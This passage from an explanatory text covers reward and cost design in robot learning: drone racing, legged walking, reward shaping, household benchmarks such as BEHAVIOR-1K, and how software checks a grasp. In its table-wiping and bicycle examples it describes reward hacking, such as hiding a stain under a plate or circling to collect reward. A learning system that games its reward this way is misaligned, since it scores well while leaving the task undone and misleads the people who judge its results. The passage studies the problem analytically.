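The team added the penalty on abrupt commands because an early policy flew by repeatedly switching the motors between their lowest and highest settings, which overheated them. The simulator tracked each motor's speed but not its temperature, so the overheating could not show up in simulation. The team also tried penalising low commands, but penalising abrupt changes worked better.

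The Delft team trained several policies with different trade-offs between speed and reliability by changing the weights and the amount of variation in the simulator. The policy that finished the two laps in about 23 seconds succeeded in 38 of 43 flights. One that took about 17 seconds succeeded in five of seven, and it won the main time trial. As with the gripper on its rail, there is no mathematical way to choose between them.

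Choosing a reward was harder for races with several drones. Swift's policy received no information about its opponent, and four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone. The Delft drone, which couldn't detect other drones either, flew into one in a four-drone race and came third. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) simulated races between four copies of a policy that had been trained to fly alone. The copies took the same racing line and collided at the first gate with 85% probability.

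As a remedy, Geles and colleagues trained each policy against a varied pool of opponents and added a reward term for keeping a distance. In simulation, the resulting policy completed about 90% of the course in races between four copies, but only 56% in races between eight. Against other policies, its laps were 0.03 seconds slower than those of policies trained alone. In real races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, the drones finished ahead of him almost every time. But Schaepper flew only nine of these races, and a motion-capture system gave the drones the positions and speeds of all competitors, while he had a video feed. The right weight for the distance term also depends on how the race is scored. Geles and colleagues note that if only first place counts, the reckless policy may still be better, since it wins more often when it survives.

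A human won the January 2026 championship in Abu Dhabi. Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* reports that the Technology Innovation Institute's team flew the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, and the Delft laboratory the second fastest, at 12.832. In the final against the human champion MinChan Kim, the institute's drone drew level at four heats each, then clipped a gate in the ninth and couldn't recover. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, quotes one of the team's researchers as saying that Kim's ability to recover from a fall made the difference. The researcher also said that unfamiliar lighting and air disturbed by nearby drones could make the machine lose control. Swift had similar weaknesses. Its training attempts ended at the first crash, so the policy never practised recovering from one.

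### When pushing towards the goal doesn't work

Todorov argues that a control problem can be easy even when it has non-linear dynamics, many joints and noise, as long as pushing towards the goal always works. Engineers often blame these features for the difficulty of control, but he argues that they can only make an already hard problem harder.

Todorov's example is an arm with more joints than it needs to reach a target. The controller is one line:

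$$u = k\,J(q)^{\mathsf T}\,(y^* - y(q))$$

Here q is the list of joint angles, y(q) is the position of the hand, y* is the target, and k sets the strength of the push. J is the Jacobian, a table of how far the hand moves when each joint turns slightly. Each motor supplies the torque that a spring stretched from the hand to the target would exert on its joint. The arm is non-linear and infinitely many postures put the hand in the right place, but the controller doesn't have to plan a path or choose a speed because the damping in the arm handles both. A second term can pull the spare joints towards a comfortable posture without moving the hand.

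Some constraints add little difficulty. A joint limit doesn't matter when the direct path to the goal stays within it. A hand that has to stay on a table top while wiping can follow the part of the push that runs along the surface. Todorov names three that do make a problem hard.

One is *under-actuation*, where the robot can't directly push everything it needs to move. A cup has no motors, and neither does the torso of a walking robot, which can only move forward through forces at the feet. A drone's four rotors all push along the same axis, so it has to tilt to move sideways. The *split-S*, a standard racing manoeuvre, is an extreme case. The drone flies through an upper gate, rolls over, and dives through half a loop to pass through a gate directly below in the opposite direction.

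Obstacles can also make a task hard, even when the cost is known. Suppose the robot must place a cup on a shelf directly above its hand. A cost based on distance to the target acts like a spring, pulling the hand up against the underside of the shelf and holding it there. To succeed, the hand must first move out and away from the target, which raises the cost before lowering it.

Contact causes a different problem, because the dynamics change abruptly when two things touch. While the fingers are a centimetre from the cup, small changes in the motor commands don't affect the cup. Once the fingers touch it, the same changes can slide it, tip it or knock it over. The number of possible contact sequences also grows quickly. Four feet can be on or off the ground in 16 combinations, so there are about a trillion sequences of ten combinations, before counting whether each foot grips or slips.

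Walking is hard in Todorov's sense, meaning that no simple rule works and a computer has to search for a solution. It involves both under-actuation and contact, and on stairs it also involves obstacles. Todorov recommends optimal control for exactly these problems, and for walking the search now succeeds, with a computer able to learn it in 15 or 20 minutes.

*Why robotics is hard* (2020), a blog post by a member of a robot football team, puts more weight on the difficulties that Todorov plays down. It points out that a chess program can list every legal move, while a robot chooses voltages from a continuous range, often hundreds of times a second and with only a partial view of its surroundings. The walking results support Todorov on the number of dimensions, because Seo and colleagues trained humanoids with all their joints in use, but the racing results support the blog post on noise.

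Kaufmann and colleagues tested this in simulation by comparing Swift with a planner that computed the fastest possible trajectory in advance and followed it with model predictive control. With simplified dynamics and perfect knowledge of the drone's state, the planner flew the fastest laps. With realistic errors in either the dynamics or the state, it couldn't complete a single lap. Two learned policies trained without measurements of those errors couldn't either. A slow, well-damped arm has time to correct a bad reading, but a drone at 22 metres per second covers almost 90 centimetres in the 40 milliseconds Swift takes to turn a sensor reading into a command.

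### What a perfect cost leaves unsolved

Even with an exact model, the search can be too large. In 1979 the computer scientist John Reif proved that finding a collision-free path for a body with many joints among obstacles is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Every known algorithm for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case, and no cost function changes that. An arm with seven joints and 100 positions per joint has 100 trillion postures, and each further joint multiplies the number by 100. The proof concerns the worst arrangement of obstacles, and few kitchens are nearly that difficult. Practical planners work because they give up the guarantee of finding a path whenever one exists.

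Missing feedback is a more common obstacle. A robot that can't yet climb a low step learns little from failing on a high one, even with nine reward terms. Rudin and colleagues found it essential to start on easier ground. Each simulated robot began on low stairs or gentle slopes, moved up a level when it walked off its eight-metre square, and moved down a level if it covered less than half the distance its commanded speed required. Steps grew from 5 to 20 centimetres over the training. Kaufmann and colleagues started each simulated drone at a random gate, in a state close to one that an earlier flight had reached there, so the policy could train on the sixth gate before it could reliably pass the first five. Both methods depend on being able to place the robot anywhere freely.

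The simulator also has to be close enough to reality, and the teams handled its errors in different ways. Rudin and colleagues varied the ground friction between 0.5 and 1.25, pushed the robots every ten seconds, and used a neural network to imitate ANYmal's springy motors, which are hard to describe with equations. The Delft team varied most of its drone's physical properties by 40% or 50% in training. The policy completed its fastest lap even though the forces and motor speeds at times differed from the standard model by more than 30%. Kaufmann and colleagues instead flew the real drone for about 50 seconds under motion capture, measured how far its movements and its own position estimates differed from the simulation, and added those differences to the simulator.

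None of these teams had to model much contact. A drone that is flying well touches only air. A walking robot touches the ground mostly with its feet, and both walking teams ended an attempt if the robot's body hit the ground. To save computing time, Rudin and colleagues left every part of the robot except the feet, shanks, knees and body out of the collision calculation. Grasping can't be simplified this way, because the fingers have to touch the object, and the friction between them determines whether it stays in the hand.

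Finally, the policy needs information that the robot's sensors may not provide. ANYmal builds a map of the ground from laser scans. On the real robot, this map was so imperfect that Rudin and colleagues limited the commanded speed to 0.6 metres per second. In simulation, the same policy had climbed 20-centimetre stairs almost every time at 0.75 metres per second. The Delft drone's accelerometer couldn't measure more than 16 times the acceleration of gravity. Hard turns and vibration exceeded that limit, so the position estimate drifted and two flights of the 17-second policy crashed. The team fixed this by using the acceleration predicted by their model whenever the sensor reading differed too much from it. A loose camera cable also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images across ten flights.

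The Delft simulator predicted lap times well but not crash rates, because it didn't accurately reproduce the errors in the drone's estimate of its own position. *On Your Own* (2025) shows that measurement equipment can matter even when the drone doesn't use it in the race. Its drone beat professional pilots in an arena where tracking data was available for tuning the system, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without such data.

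### What walking and racing have in common

For both skills, the simulator already stores everything the reward measures, such as distances, speeds, joint angles and contacts. The real robot can estimate most of what its policy needs, with some help from motion capture or a map of the track. The simulator's errors are small enough that random variation or a minute of flight data can compensate for them. Resetting the simulation takes almost no time or effort.

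Under these conditions, the claim that a cost function makes a task easier to automate holds up well. Nobody designed ANYmal's trot or Swift's line through the split-S, and in both cases the computer found the movement in under an hour. But engineers still had to come up with the cost functions, and they arrived at them partly by watching robots drag their legs and overheat their motors. Good measurements are also necessary. Even if the planner has a good cost function, the right set of actions and an exact model of the drone, the drone can still miss every gate without a good estimate of its position.

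Racing also has the advantage that its rules already define success, and geometry determines whether a drone has passed through a gate. The hardest question left for the engineers was how much risk to accept for a faster lap.

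## Why can the cost of an everyday task not simply be written down?

Housework has no rulebook like the one for drone racing, and two people who share a kitchen can disagree about whether the table is clean. Suppose an engineer wants a robot arm to wipe a coffee stain and some crumbs off the table, using a cloth and an overhead camera.

The engineer might begin by rewarding the movement, with a point for every stroke of the hand across the table. The joint sensors measure strokes reliably. But the robot can earn as many points without the cloth, and probably more, because the cloth adds drag.

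If the robot is rewarded for the result, it can score well by hiding the stain instead of wiping it up. Suppose the camera counts coffee-coloured pixels, say 4,000 at the start, and the robot earns a point for each one that disappears. Careful wiping might bring the count down to 200 in a minute, but the robot can bring it to zero in a second by covering the stain with its forearm or a plate.

The engineer can make the software wait until the arm has withdrawn before it counts, and can also require every plate to be back in its place and the cloth to be in the sink. The robot then has to remove the stain, but it still only has to get the crumbs off the table, and sweeping them onto the floor is quicker than collecting them.

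| What the robot earns points for | How to score well without doing the job |
|---|---|
| Strokes of the hand across the table | Wipe with no cloth |
| Fewer stain pixels | Cover the stain with the arm |
| Fewer stain pixels once the arm has withdrawn | Cover the stain with a plate or the cloth |
| The same, with plates and cloth back in place | Sweep the crumbs onto the floor |
| The same, with a second camera on the floor | Push the crumbs under the fruit bowl |

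Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for behaviour that scores well with the evaluator without fulfilling the task. An engineer can revise the cost formula to block each shortcut they think of, but the search for a policy uses only the formula, so it can still end up at any shortcut that remains.

### Four difficulties in one chore

The cost of an everyday task is hard to write down partly because it can depend on quantities that no sensor measures directly. A thin film of grease can look just like clean varnish to an ordinary camera, which can't detect stickiness either. A simulator could store the amount of grease as a number, but a real robot would have to detect it, perhaps by dragging a fingertip across the surface and measuring the friction. That test would have to work on wood, glass and oilcloth.

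People also leave conditions unstated. Someone who asks for a clean table doesn't usually add that the half-finished jigsaw puzzle should stay where it is. The safety tests in *LEASH* (2026) use orders with such gaps. In one test, the order is "Put the phone in the bowl", but the bowl contains water. In another, the robot is told to put a cup in a basket, but the cup is full of milk and a power strip lies on the direct path. A robot could follow either order exactly and still ruin the phone or spill milk on the power strip. The right conditions also vary from home to home. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), which introduced a set of 100 simulated household chores, notes that the definition of an activity "can differ by time, place, or person".

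An engineer who tests a reward on one table can easily miss these conditions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how designers make sure a reward works in the training situations they picture, but the same reward leads to unwanted behaviour when the robot meets a new one. For example, a reward tuned on bare tables contains nothing about jigsaws. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, infer which other goals would also explain it, and plan cautiously where those goals conflict. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the harm from badly specified rewards.

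Trade-offs between aims remain even when the engineer has listed and measured everything. Suppose a stain covers 64 square centimetres, each pass of the cloth removes half of what is left, and each pass costs w points for time and wear on the varnish. The total cost after n passes is

$$\frac{64}{2^n} + w\,n$$

Successive passes remove 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 square centimetres, and another pass is worthwhile if it removes more than w. With w = 3, the robot stops after four passes and leaves 4 square centimetres. With w = 10, it stops after two and leaves 16. A person has to choose w, as with the gripper's r. The owner of an antique table and the owner of a café would choose differently, and probably neither has ever thought of the choice as a number of points per pass.

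Side effects are changes outside the part of the world that the cost describes. If the cost of wiping away a stain describes only the stain, crumbs knocked onto the floor are a side effect. Nobody can list every possible side effect. Penalising every change except the removal of the stain would also penalise changes the task requires, such as moving a vase to wipe under it and getting the cloth dirty.

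These difficulties need different remedies. A better camera might detect the grease, but it wouldn't show how much varnish is worth losing to remove a coffee ring. Asking the owner might settle that and the question of the jigsaw, but the owner can't list every side effect in advance.

### Choosing what the state contains

To write a cost function, someone must first decide what the state contains. The gripper on its rail needed one number. For a robot arm moving through empty air, the joint angles and speeds are an obvious choice. The choice is much less clear when the robot handles everyday objects.

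Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Robotic Manipulation* (2020), use buttoning a dress shirt as an example of a problem that seems simple but shows how perception and dynamics interact. Cloth can fold almost anywhere, so a full description of the shirt would need the positions of thousands of points, many of them hidden inside folds. To push one button through one hole, the robot mostly needs to know about the button, the hole and the few centimetres of cloth between them. That shorter description fails if the sleeve catches on something and pulls the hole away. Tedrake also notes that control theory usually assumes nearly smooth dynamics and simple kinds of uncertainty, while a robot that handles objects must cope with abrupt contacts and "different numbers of objects with unknown geometry and dynamics".

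Chopping an onion changes the number of objects. A whole onion's position and orientation take six numbers, three for each. Nine cuts in each of three directions turn it into about 1,000 pieces, which take 6,000 numbers even without describing their shapes. But the general problem given earlier assumes that the same list of variables describes the world at every step. A cook would summarise the board with something like the share of pieces larger than a centimetre. That is enough to judge onions for a soup, but it doesn't help decide where to cut next.

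A reasonable state for the table might record how dirty each one-centimetre square of its surface is. For a table of 120 by 80 centimetres, that is 9,600 numbers. A crumb that falls off the edge disappears from the state, so no cost function of those numbers can penalise it. To penalise crumbs on the floor, the engineer has to anticipate them and extend the state to include the floor.

Herbert Simon, another founder of artificial intelligence research, discussed problems like this in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). In his account, a *well-structured* problem has both a finite test for solutions, like McCarthy's, and a way to represent the starting point, the goal and everything the solver might reach or consider in between. An architect who has just agreed to design a house has neither. The client's wishes are vague, and the architect can't list all possible houses. Architects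 proceed by picking out smaller problems, such as the layout of a staircase, that have enough structure to solve. Simon argued that no sharp line separates well-structured from ill-structured problems, and that much of the effort in solving a problem goes into giving it structure.

Once someone has specified the cost, the actions and the dynamics, the rest may well be computation, but specifying them can be a good deal of the work.

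### Tasks that no reward can express

The usual kind of reward, called a *Markov* reward, depends on the current state and action and not on what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proves that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward can express the task.

A small example shows how this can happen. A robot wipes table A and then table B, and has a blue and a yellow cloth. The owner is happy with blue for both or yellow for both, but doesn't want one of each. The state records only which table the robot is at. A Markov reward then consists of four numbers: a_b and a_y for using blue or yellow at table A, and b_b and b_y for table B. The totals are

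$$\text{blue–blue} = a_b + b_b, \qquad \text{yellow–yellow} = a_y + b_y$$

$$\text{blue–yellow} = a_b + b_y, \qquad \text{yellow–blue} = a_y + b_b$$

The two acceptable plans together contain the same four numbers as the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same sum. The engineer therefore cannot pick four numbers that make both acceptable plans score higher than both unacceptable ones.

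One repair is to add a variable to the state that records which cloth the robot used at table A. The reward at table B can then depend on whether the colours match. Another is to keep two separate scores and require at least one point on each. The first score counts yellow at A and blue at B, and the second counts blue at A and yellow at B. The matching plans get one point on both scores, while each mixed plan gets two on one and zero on the other, so only the matching plans meet the requirement. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves more generally that rewards with several components can always characterise a given set of deterministic policies.

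Some tasks that no reward can express pose no practical problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) discusses a task that requires one policy to be preferred to another, though the two differ only in what they do in a state that neither reaches. The robot behaves the same way under both, so no reward can make one better than the other.

Abel and colleagues considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of whole attempts. They also gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markov reward can express a task and construct one if it can. But these results assume a finite environment that the designer knows exactly, and a designer who can already say which policies or attempts are better. Neither assumption holds in a real kitchen. The theorem doesn't show that table wiping is inexpressible.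 The table-wiping rewards failed simply because the engineer hadn't thought of the plate or the floor. When a Markov reward can't express a task, engineers can often fix this by putting more history into the state, so in practice the reward and the state have to be designed together.

### Extra rewards for getting closer

If the only reward is a single point for a clean table, the search gets no feedback on partial progress, so engineers add shaping rewards, for instance for picking up the cloth or touching the stain. These extra rewards can change which behaviour scores highest.

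Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In early experiments they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and the bicycle went round in circles near the start. If the goal is far away, a lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back. The program earns a reward on the way out and loses nothing on the way back, so it can go on earning rewards for ever by circling.

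A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which shaping rewards avoid such loops. They start from a *potential*, Φ(s), which is any function that gives each state a number for how promising it is. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s' is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, as before. Added up over an attempt of T steps, nearly everything cancels:

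$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is zero wherever an attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward that can't be written in this form changes the best policy for some task in some environment.

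For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, each lap gains 40 and loses 40. For the table, Φ could be minus the stained area. Wiping ten square centimetres clean gains ten points, and spilling coffee on them again loses ten. A bonus that counted only newly cleaned patches would reward a robot for repeatedly spilling coffee and wiping it up. The progress term in Swift, the racing drone, has almost the same form between one gate and the next, since flying away from the gate loses as much reward as flying towards it gains. The reward for keeping ANYmal's feet in the air has a different form. Rudin and colleagues added it to change the gait, so they were not trying to leave the best policy unchanged.

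The theorem guarantees only that correct shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so any mistake in the engineer's original reward remains. If that reward is for a table with no visible stain, covering the stain with a plate is still the best policy, however much shaping is added. The theorem also doesn't help with choosing the potential Φ, and a poor choice can lead the learning program in the wrong direction for a long time, even though the best policy is unchanged.

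### Adjusting the reward until the robot behaves

Other researchers have also adjusted their rewards by trial and error, as Rudin and colleagues did. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and colleagues corresponded with researchers who had trained driving policies. The replies described how the rewards in eight publications were designed, and all eight had involved some form of trial and error. Of the ten papers Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an attempt.

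Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the habit of designing rewards by trial and error in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using computer experiments and observing experienced practitioners at work. In the experiments, a reward could be overfitted to the learning algorithm and its settings, so that a different reward worked better when the algorithm changed. A well-tuned reward that an engineer shares with another laboratory may therefore work only with the original training program.

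The experts' task was a small grid game in which an agent should eat as much as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different places. Booth and colleagues found that they typically judged how good each situation was by itself and gave it a matching number. Learning algorithms maximise the total of these numbers over time, and the behaviour with the highest total can differ from what the experts wanted.

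Suppose an agent in a simplified version of the game gets 1 point for each step when it is fed and not thirsty, 0.6 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both hungry and thirsty. If it eats for ten steps, becomes thirsty, then walks six steps to the water and six steps back, it earns 10 − 6 + 3.6 = 7.6 points in 22 steps, or about 0.35 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.6 per step. The reward therefore wrongly favors never eating, even though the three numbers look right and are in a sensible order.

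Trial and error worked for walking and racing, where engineers could see a dragging leg and measure an overheating motor. An engineer watching a video of a table will notice a plate sitting on the stain but may miss the film of grease, and will discover the jigsaw problem only if a training run includes a jigsaw.

### Household chores as logical conditions

The most thorough attempt to write down household tasks is *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities. It draws on a survey of what people want robots to do for them, and has 50 simulated scenes, including houses, gardens and restaurants, with more than 9,000 objects. Its simulator, OmniGibson, handles liquids and cloth as well as rigid objects.

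Each activity has a goal in a formal language called BDDL. A goal is a combination of logical conditions that a program can check against the simulator's state. For the coffee table, a goal of this kind might look like this in simplified notation:

```
(and
  (not (covered table stain))
  (not (covered table crumbs))
  (inside cloth sink))
```

This avoids several of the earlier problems. The simulator knows whether there is a stain under the plate, so hiding it doesn't help, and the goal leaves the robot free to wipe in any way it likes. Where there are several acceptable outcomes, the goal can list them as alternatives. The organisers of the annual competition based on the benchmark rank entries by a *Q-score*, which gives partial credit. As BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* explains, the scoring program computes the fraction of conditions that the robot has satisfied, using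 whichever alternative fits best:

$$Q = \max_k \frac{\text{conditions satisfied in alternative } k}{\text{conditions in alternative } k}$$

A robot that removes the stain, leaves the crumbs and puts the cloth in the sink would score two thirds.

The 2026 challenge had 100 tasks, up from 50 in 2025. Robots had to find objects, move between rooms and use both arms, within 1.5 times the average human completion time. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the official results. The winning entry, from a Huawei team, fully completed 48.2% of its attempts and had a Q-score of 0.683. The second-placed entry, from He, Ye and colleagues, reached 41.2% and 0.615. The 2025 winner reached 12.4% and 0.260.

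The two years had different tasks and time limits, but easier new tasks don't explain the rise. On the 50 tasks from 2025, He and colleagues' system completed 38.1% of attempts in their own tests, under a stricter limit than the 2025 entries had. Its results varied enormously from task to task:

| Task | Average Q-score | Full successes in 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up trash | 1.00 | 30 |
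| Washing a baseball cap | 0.73 | 22 |
| Sorting vegetables | 0.71 | 1 |
| Picking up toys | 0.45 | 0 |
| Cleaning a patio | 0.03 | 1 |
| Cleaning a trumpet | 0.00 | 0 |

Partial credit can hide how rarely a robot completes a task. The robot satisfied about 70% of the conditions for sorting vegetables but almost never finished the job. The trumpet example shows that a task can be hard even with a precise goal and a program that checks it.

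He and colleagues trained a network to predict upcoming video together with the robot's actions, rather than using the goals as a cost function to optimise. The training data came mainly from 20,000 human demonstrations the organisers supplied, plus successful attempts by an earlier system. The logical goals served mostly to judge results. The winning team also went beyond optimising a formula. According to 网易's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026), a Chinese news report, coding agents wrote programs for the robot, then read the logs and watched the videos to find out what had gone wrong, such as when a grasp command had returned success while the object was still on the table. People could make corrections while the agents were building the programs.

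A reliable check for success is still valuable. When He and colleagues took the best result for each starting arrangement from all their past runs, full success rose to 79.5%. This figure is optimistic because it combines different versions of the system and assumes that the robot can start again from the same arrangement. But for many arrangements at least one attempt succeeded, and the simulator's goal check identified it.

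Unfamiliar situations cause part of the remaining difficulty. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), from the team that came ninth, reports that in seven of the ten public test arrangements, a tray of bacon was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in any of the 199 training demonstrations. The goal was just as precise with the tray on the lower shelf.

### What the logical conditions leave out

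The coffee table goal above does not include the floor or the vase, so a robot that sweeps the crumbs onto the floor and breaks the vase on the way to the sink still gets a perfect Q-score. Someone could add conditions for both, but would then be back to listing side effects one by one.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, criticise BEHAVIOR-1K and similar benchmarks for defining success purely as reaching the goal, so that a policy can look successful even if it would wreck things in a real home. Their remedy is an add-on that gives every simulated object, and the robot itself, a health value from 100 down to 0. Forces, extreme temperatures and liquids reduce it. For forces, the damage at each moment is

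$$d = \Lambda \,\max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\; 0)$$

F_∥ is the part of the contact force in the direction of the object's acceleration, as in a knock, and F_⊥ is the rest, as in a squeeze. The weights α and β set how sensitive the object is to each, E is the load it can take without harm, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up beyond that load. For a vase with α = β = 1, E = 20 newtons and Λ = 2, a 15-newton push does no damage, and a 30-newton knock takes off 20 points.

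The same formula applies to any object in any task, so the engineer no longer needs separate rules for the vase during wiping and dusting. Someone still has to choose the thresholds for each kind of object and decide how much damage to accept for a given amount of cleaning. The robot could also still sweep crumbs off the table onto the floor without a penalty, because crumbs on the floor don't damage anything.

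Simulated checks can also be wrong about whether the robot achieved the goal. For *SafeCasa* (2026), annotators reviewed 600 simulated attempts at six pick-and-place tasks, and the simulator's success label sometimes didn't match what they saw the robot do.

In the BEHAVIOR challenge, the robot's policy receives only camera images, depth measurements and readings from its own body, while the scoring program reads the simulator's full state. In a physical kitchen, an engineer would not have that state and would have to score the task from measurements such as the number of coffee-coloured pixels in a camera image, which would not show whether there was coffee under a plate.

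## How does a program tell whether a robot has grasped an object?

Even for a task as simple as picking up an object, software has to judge whether the robot succeeded. Suppose a warehouse robot has to take one blue mug out of a bin and put it in a customer's box. The gripper has to hold something and lift it clear of the bin. That object has to be the blue mug, with no second item stuck to it and no new crack, and the robot has to release it inside the box. The software needs separate evidence for each condition, and any of that evidence can be misleading.

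| Condition | Possible evidence | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Finger opening, suction pressure, touch | The fingers have closed on the edge of the bin |
| Lifted | Height of the arm, with a load on the gripper | The mug slips out a second later |
| The right object | Barcode, camera image, weight | A green mug weighs the same |
| Only one | Weight, several camera views | A light item hangs behind a heavy one |
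| Undamaged | Video of the whole movement | The crack is inside the packaging |
| Released in place | Image of the box afterwards | The mug is in the box but upside down |

Laboratory experiments often test only holding and lifting, since the experimenter has chosen the object and can see whether it breaks. In *Whole-Body Proprioceptive Morphing* (2025), a grasp succeeds if the gripper lifts the object and holds it for five seconds without visible slipping. Simulation allows a stricter test. *IORA* (2026) pushes the held object in six directions: up, down, left, right, forwards and backwards. The grasp counts as a hold only if

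$$\Delta t_f \le \delta_t \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta\phi_f \le \delta_\phi \quad \text{for every push } f$$

where Δt is the furthest the object shifts, Δφ is the most it turns, and the two δs are limits that the engineers set.

### Sensors in the hand

The simplest check uses the gripper's own position reading. If the robot commands the fingers to close fully and they stop seven centimetres apart, something is between them. *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (von Drigalski, Nakashima and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot system that used this check in an assembly contest. The robot lifted the gripper out of the parts bin, tried to close it again, and counted the pick as a success if the fingers still didn't meet. Closing the gripper again away from the bin ruled out the possibility that the bin itself had stopped the fingers.

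This check fails on thin objects because the fingers close almost completely around a washer or an envelope. Von Drigalski and colleagues couldn't use it on their precision gripper because its flexible, partly 3D-printed construction made the width reading too inaccurate. The instructions for an AI-controlled robot in *RoboVerify* (2026) warn that blocked fingers don't prove the robot has kept hold of the object, and that nearly closed fingers may be holding a thin part.

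A rise in motor current as the gripper closes also suggests contact, because a motor draws more current when it pushes against resistance. But the current rises too when the fingers press against each other or the side of the bin, and a soft toy may hardly raise it. To make a load reading more informative, *AGM* (2026) requires the load to persist while the arm rises three centimetres. As a visual check, software also tracks a grid of image points around the gripper and requires more than eight pixels of movement, about half the 16 or so that a three-centimetre lift produces. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a test of GPT-6 Astra on manipulation, likewise instructs the model to verify a grasp by how the object responds to later motion, not by the closing command.

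Suction grippers can use air pressure instead. When a cup seals against a surface, the pressure in the tube falls to the pump's limit. If the cup leaks, air keeps entering and the pressure settles at an intermediate level. *CLAP* (2026) measures this pressure with a sensor that costs a few dollars, but notes that the readings change with the pump and cup. The thresholds therefore need to be reset when either is replaced. Von Drigalski and colleagues set theirs at −55 kilopascals, and in the contest the vacuum was sometimes too weak for the system to detect a screw. A program can also detect a grasp when the gripper is holding nothing, because a cup sealed against the smooth floor of a bin gives the same reading as one sealed against a box.

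Touch sensors measure pressure or deformation at the fingertips or palm, and can detect an object that is starting to slip. *TacPalm* (2024) tested a soft gripper with a touch-sensitive palm. When the robot also used touch to detect loss of contact, its success rate rose from 90% to 97%. Touch can also help predict a failure before the lift, while the robot can still change its grip. In *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (2026), a robotic hand with four fingertip sensors made 10,000 grasps of 200 objects, and adding touch data improved predictions of whether the object would stay in the hand. *Contact-Free Grasp Stability Prediction with In-Hand Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2026) reports that in earlier work, one network reached 75% accuracy from touch alone, while methods that added cameras or the object's mass reached up to 95%. Even a perfect prediction of stability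 wouldn't establish whether the robot was holding the right object.

A force sensor in the wrist or a scale under the bin can measure a change in weight. If a mug weighs 300 grams, a reading of 600 suggests that the robot has taken two. But a scale accurate to five grams can't reliably detect a two-gram washer, and a moving arm produces additional forces, so the robot may have to pause for an accurate reading. The check also requires knowing the object's weight, which is often unknown in a warehouse that keeps adding products.

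### Labelling grasps by the hundred thousand

A program can tell whether a robot has grasped an object by comparing images of the bin from before and after the robot drops whatever it is holding. This check let robots practise grasping with hardly any human help. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues collected about 800,000 grasp attempts at Google in two months, using between six and 14 robot arms at a time. People only switched on the system and changed the objects in the bins.

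The software counted a grasp as a success if the fingers had stopped more than one centimetre apart. Since this missed thin objects, the team added a drop test:

1. The robot lifts its arm out of the camera's view, still holding whatever it has grasped.
2. The camera photographs the bin.
3. The robot opens its gripper over the bin.
4. The camera photographs the bin again, and software compares the two images.

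If the gripper was empty, the images are nearly identical. If it held an object, that object is now back in the bin, so some pixels have changed. A neural network learned from these labels to predict whether a given movement of the hand would end in a successful grasp. The robot used the predictions to steer its hand and failed in 20% of 100 test grasps, compared with 35% for a system that engineers had designed manually.

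Two years later, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan et al., 2018) used the image comparison as the reward for reinforcement learning. Seven robots made 580,000 grasps over about 800 robot-hours. The reward was 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one, minus 0.05 for each step to encourage speed. The resulting policy had a 96% success rate when grasping objects it hadn't trained on. It also learned to push objects apart and to try again after a poor grip, though the reward had no term for either behaviour.

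Kalashnikov and colleagues reviewed 28 grasps that the software had labelled as failures and found that three had succeeded. They suggest that the image comparison can miss small objects. Their count covers only reported failures, so it doesn't measure how many reported successes were wrong. The result can also depend on when the software checks. In several attempts, the policy lifted a toy octopus by one tentacle and ended the attempt, but the octopus slipped out as the arm rose further. The software labelled these grasps as failures, but it would have labelled them as successes if it had checked a moment earlier.

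The drop test can also give a false positive when the gripper was empty, if an object rolls between the two photographs and changes the image. The test doesn't identify the object or count how many the robot picked up, and the drop can break fragile objects such as eggs.

### Checking with a camera

A program can also use a camera to check the gripper directly, without having the robot drop anything. Von Drigalski and colleagues held their precision gripper in front of a red table tennis racket and measured how red the image was, since a part in the gripper would cover some of the background. This was easy to set up but sensitive to the lighting.

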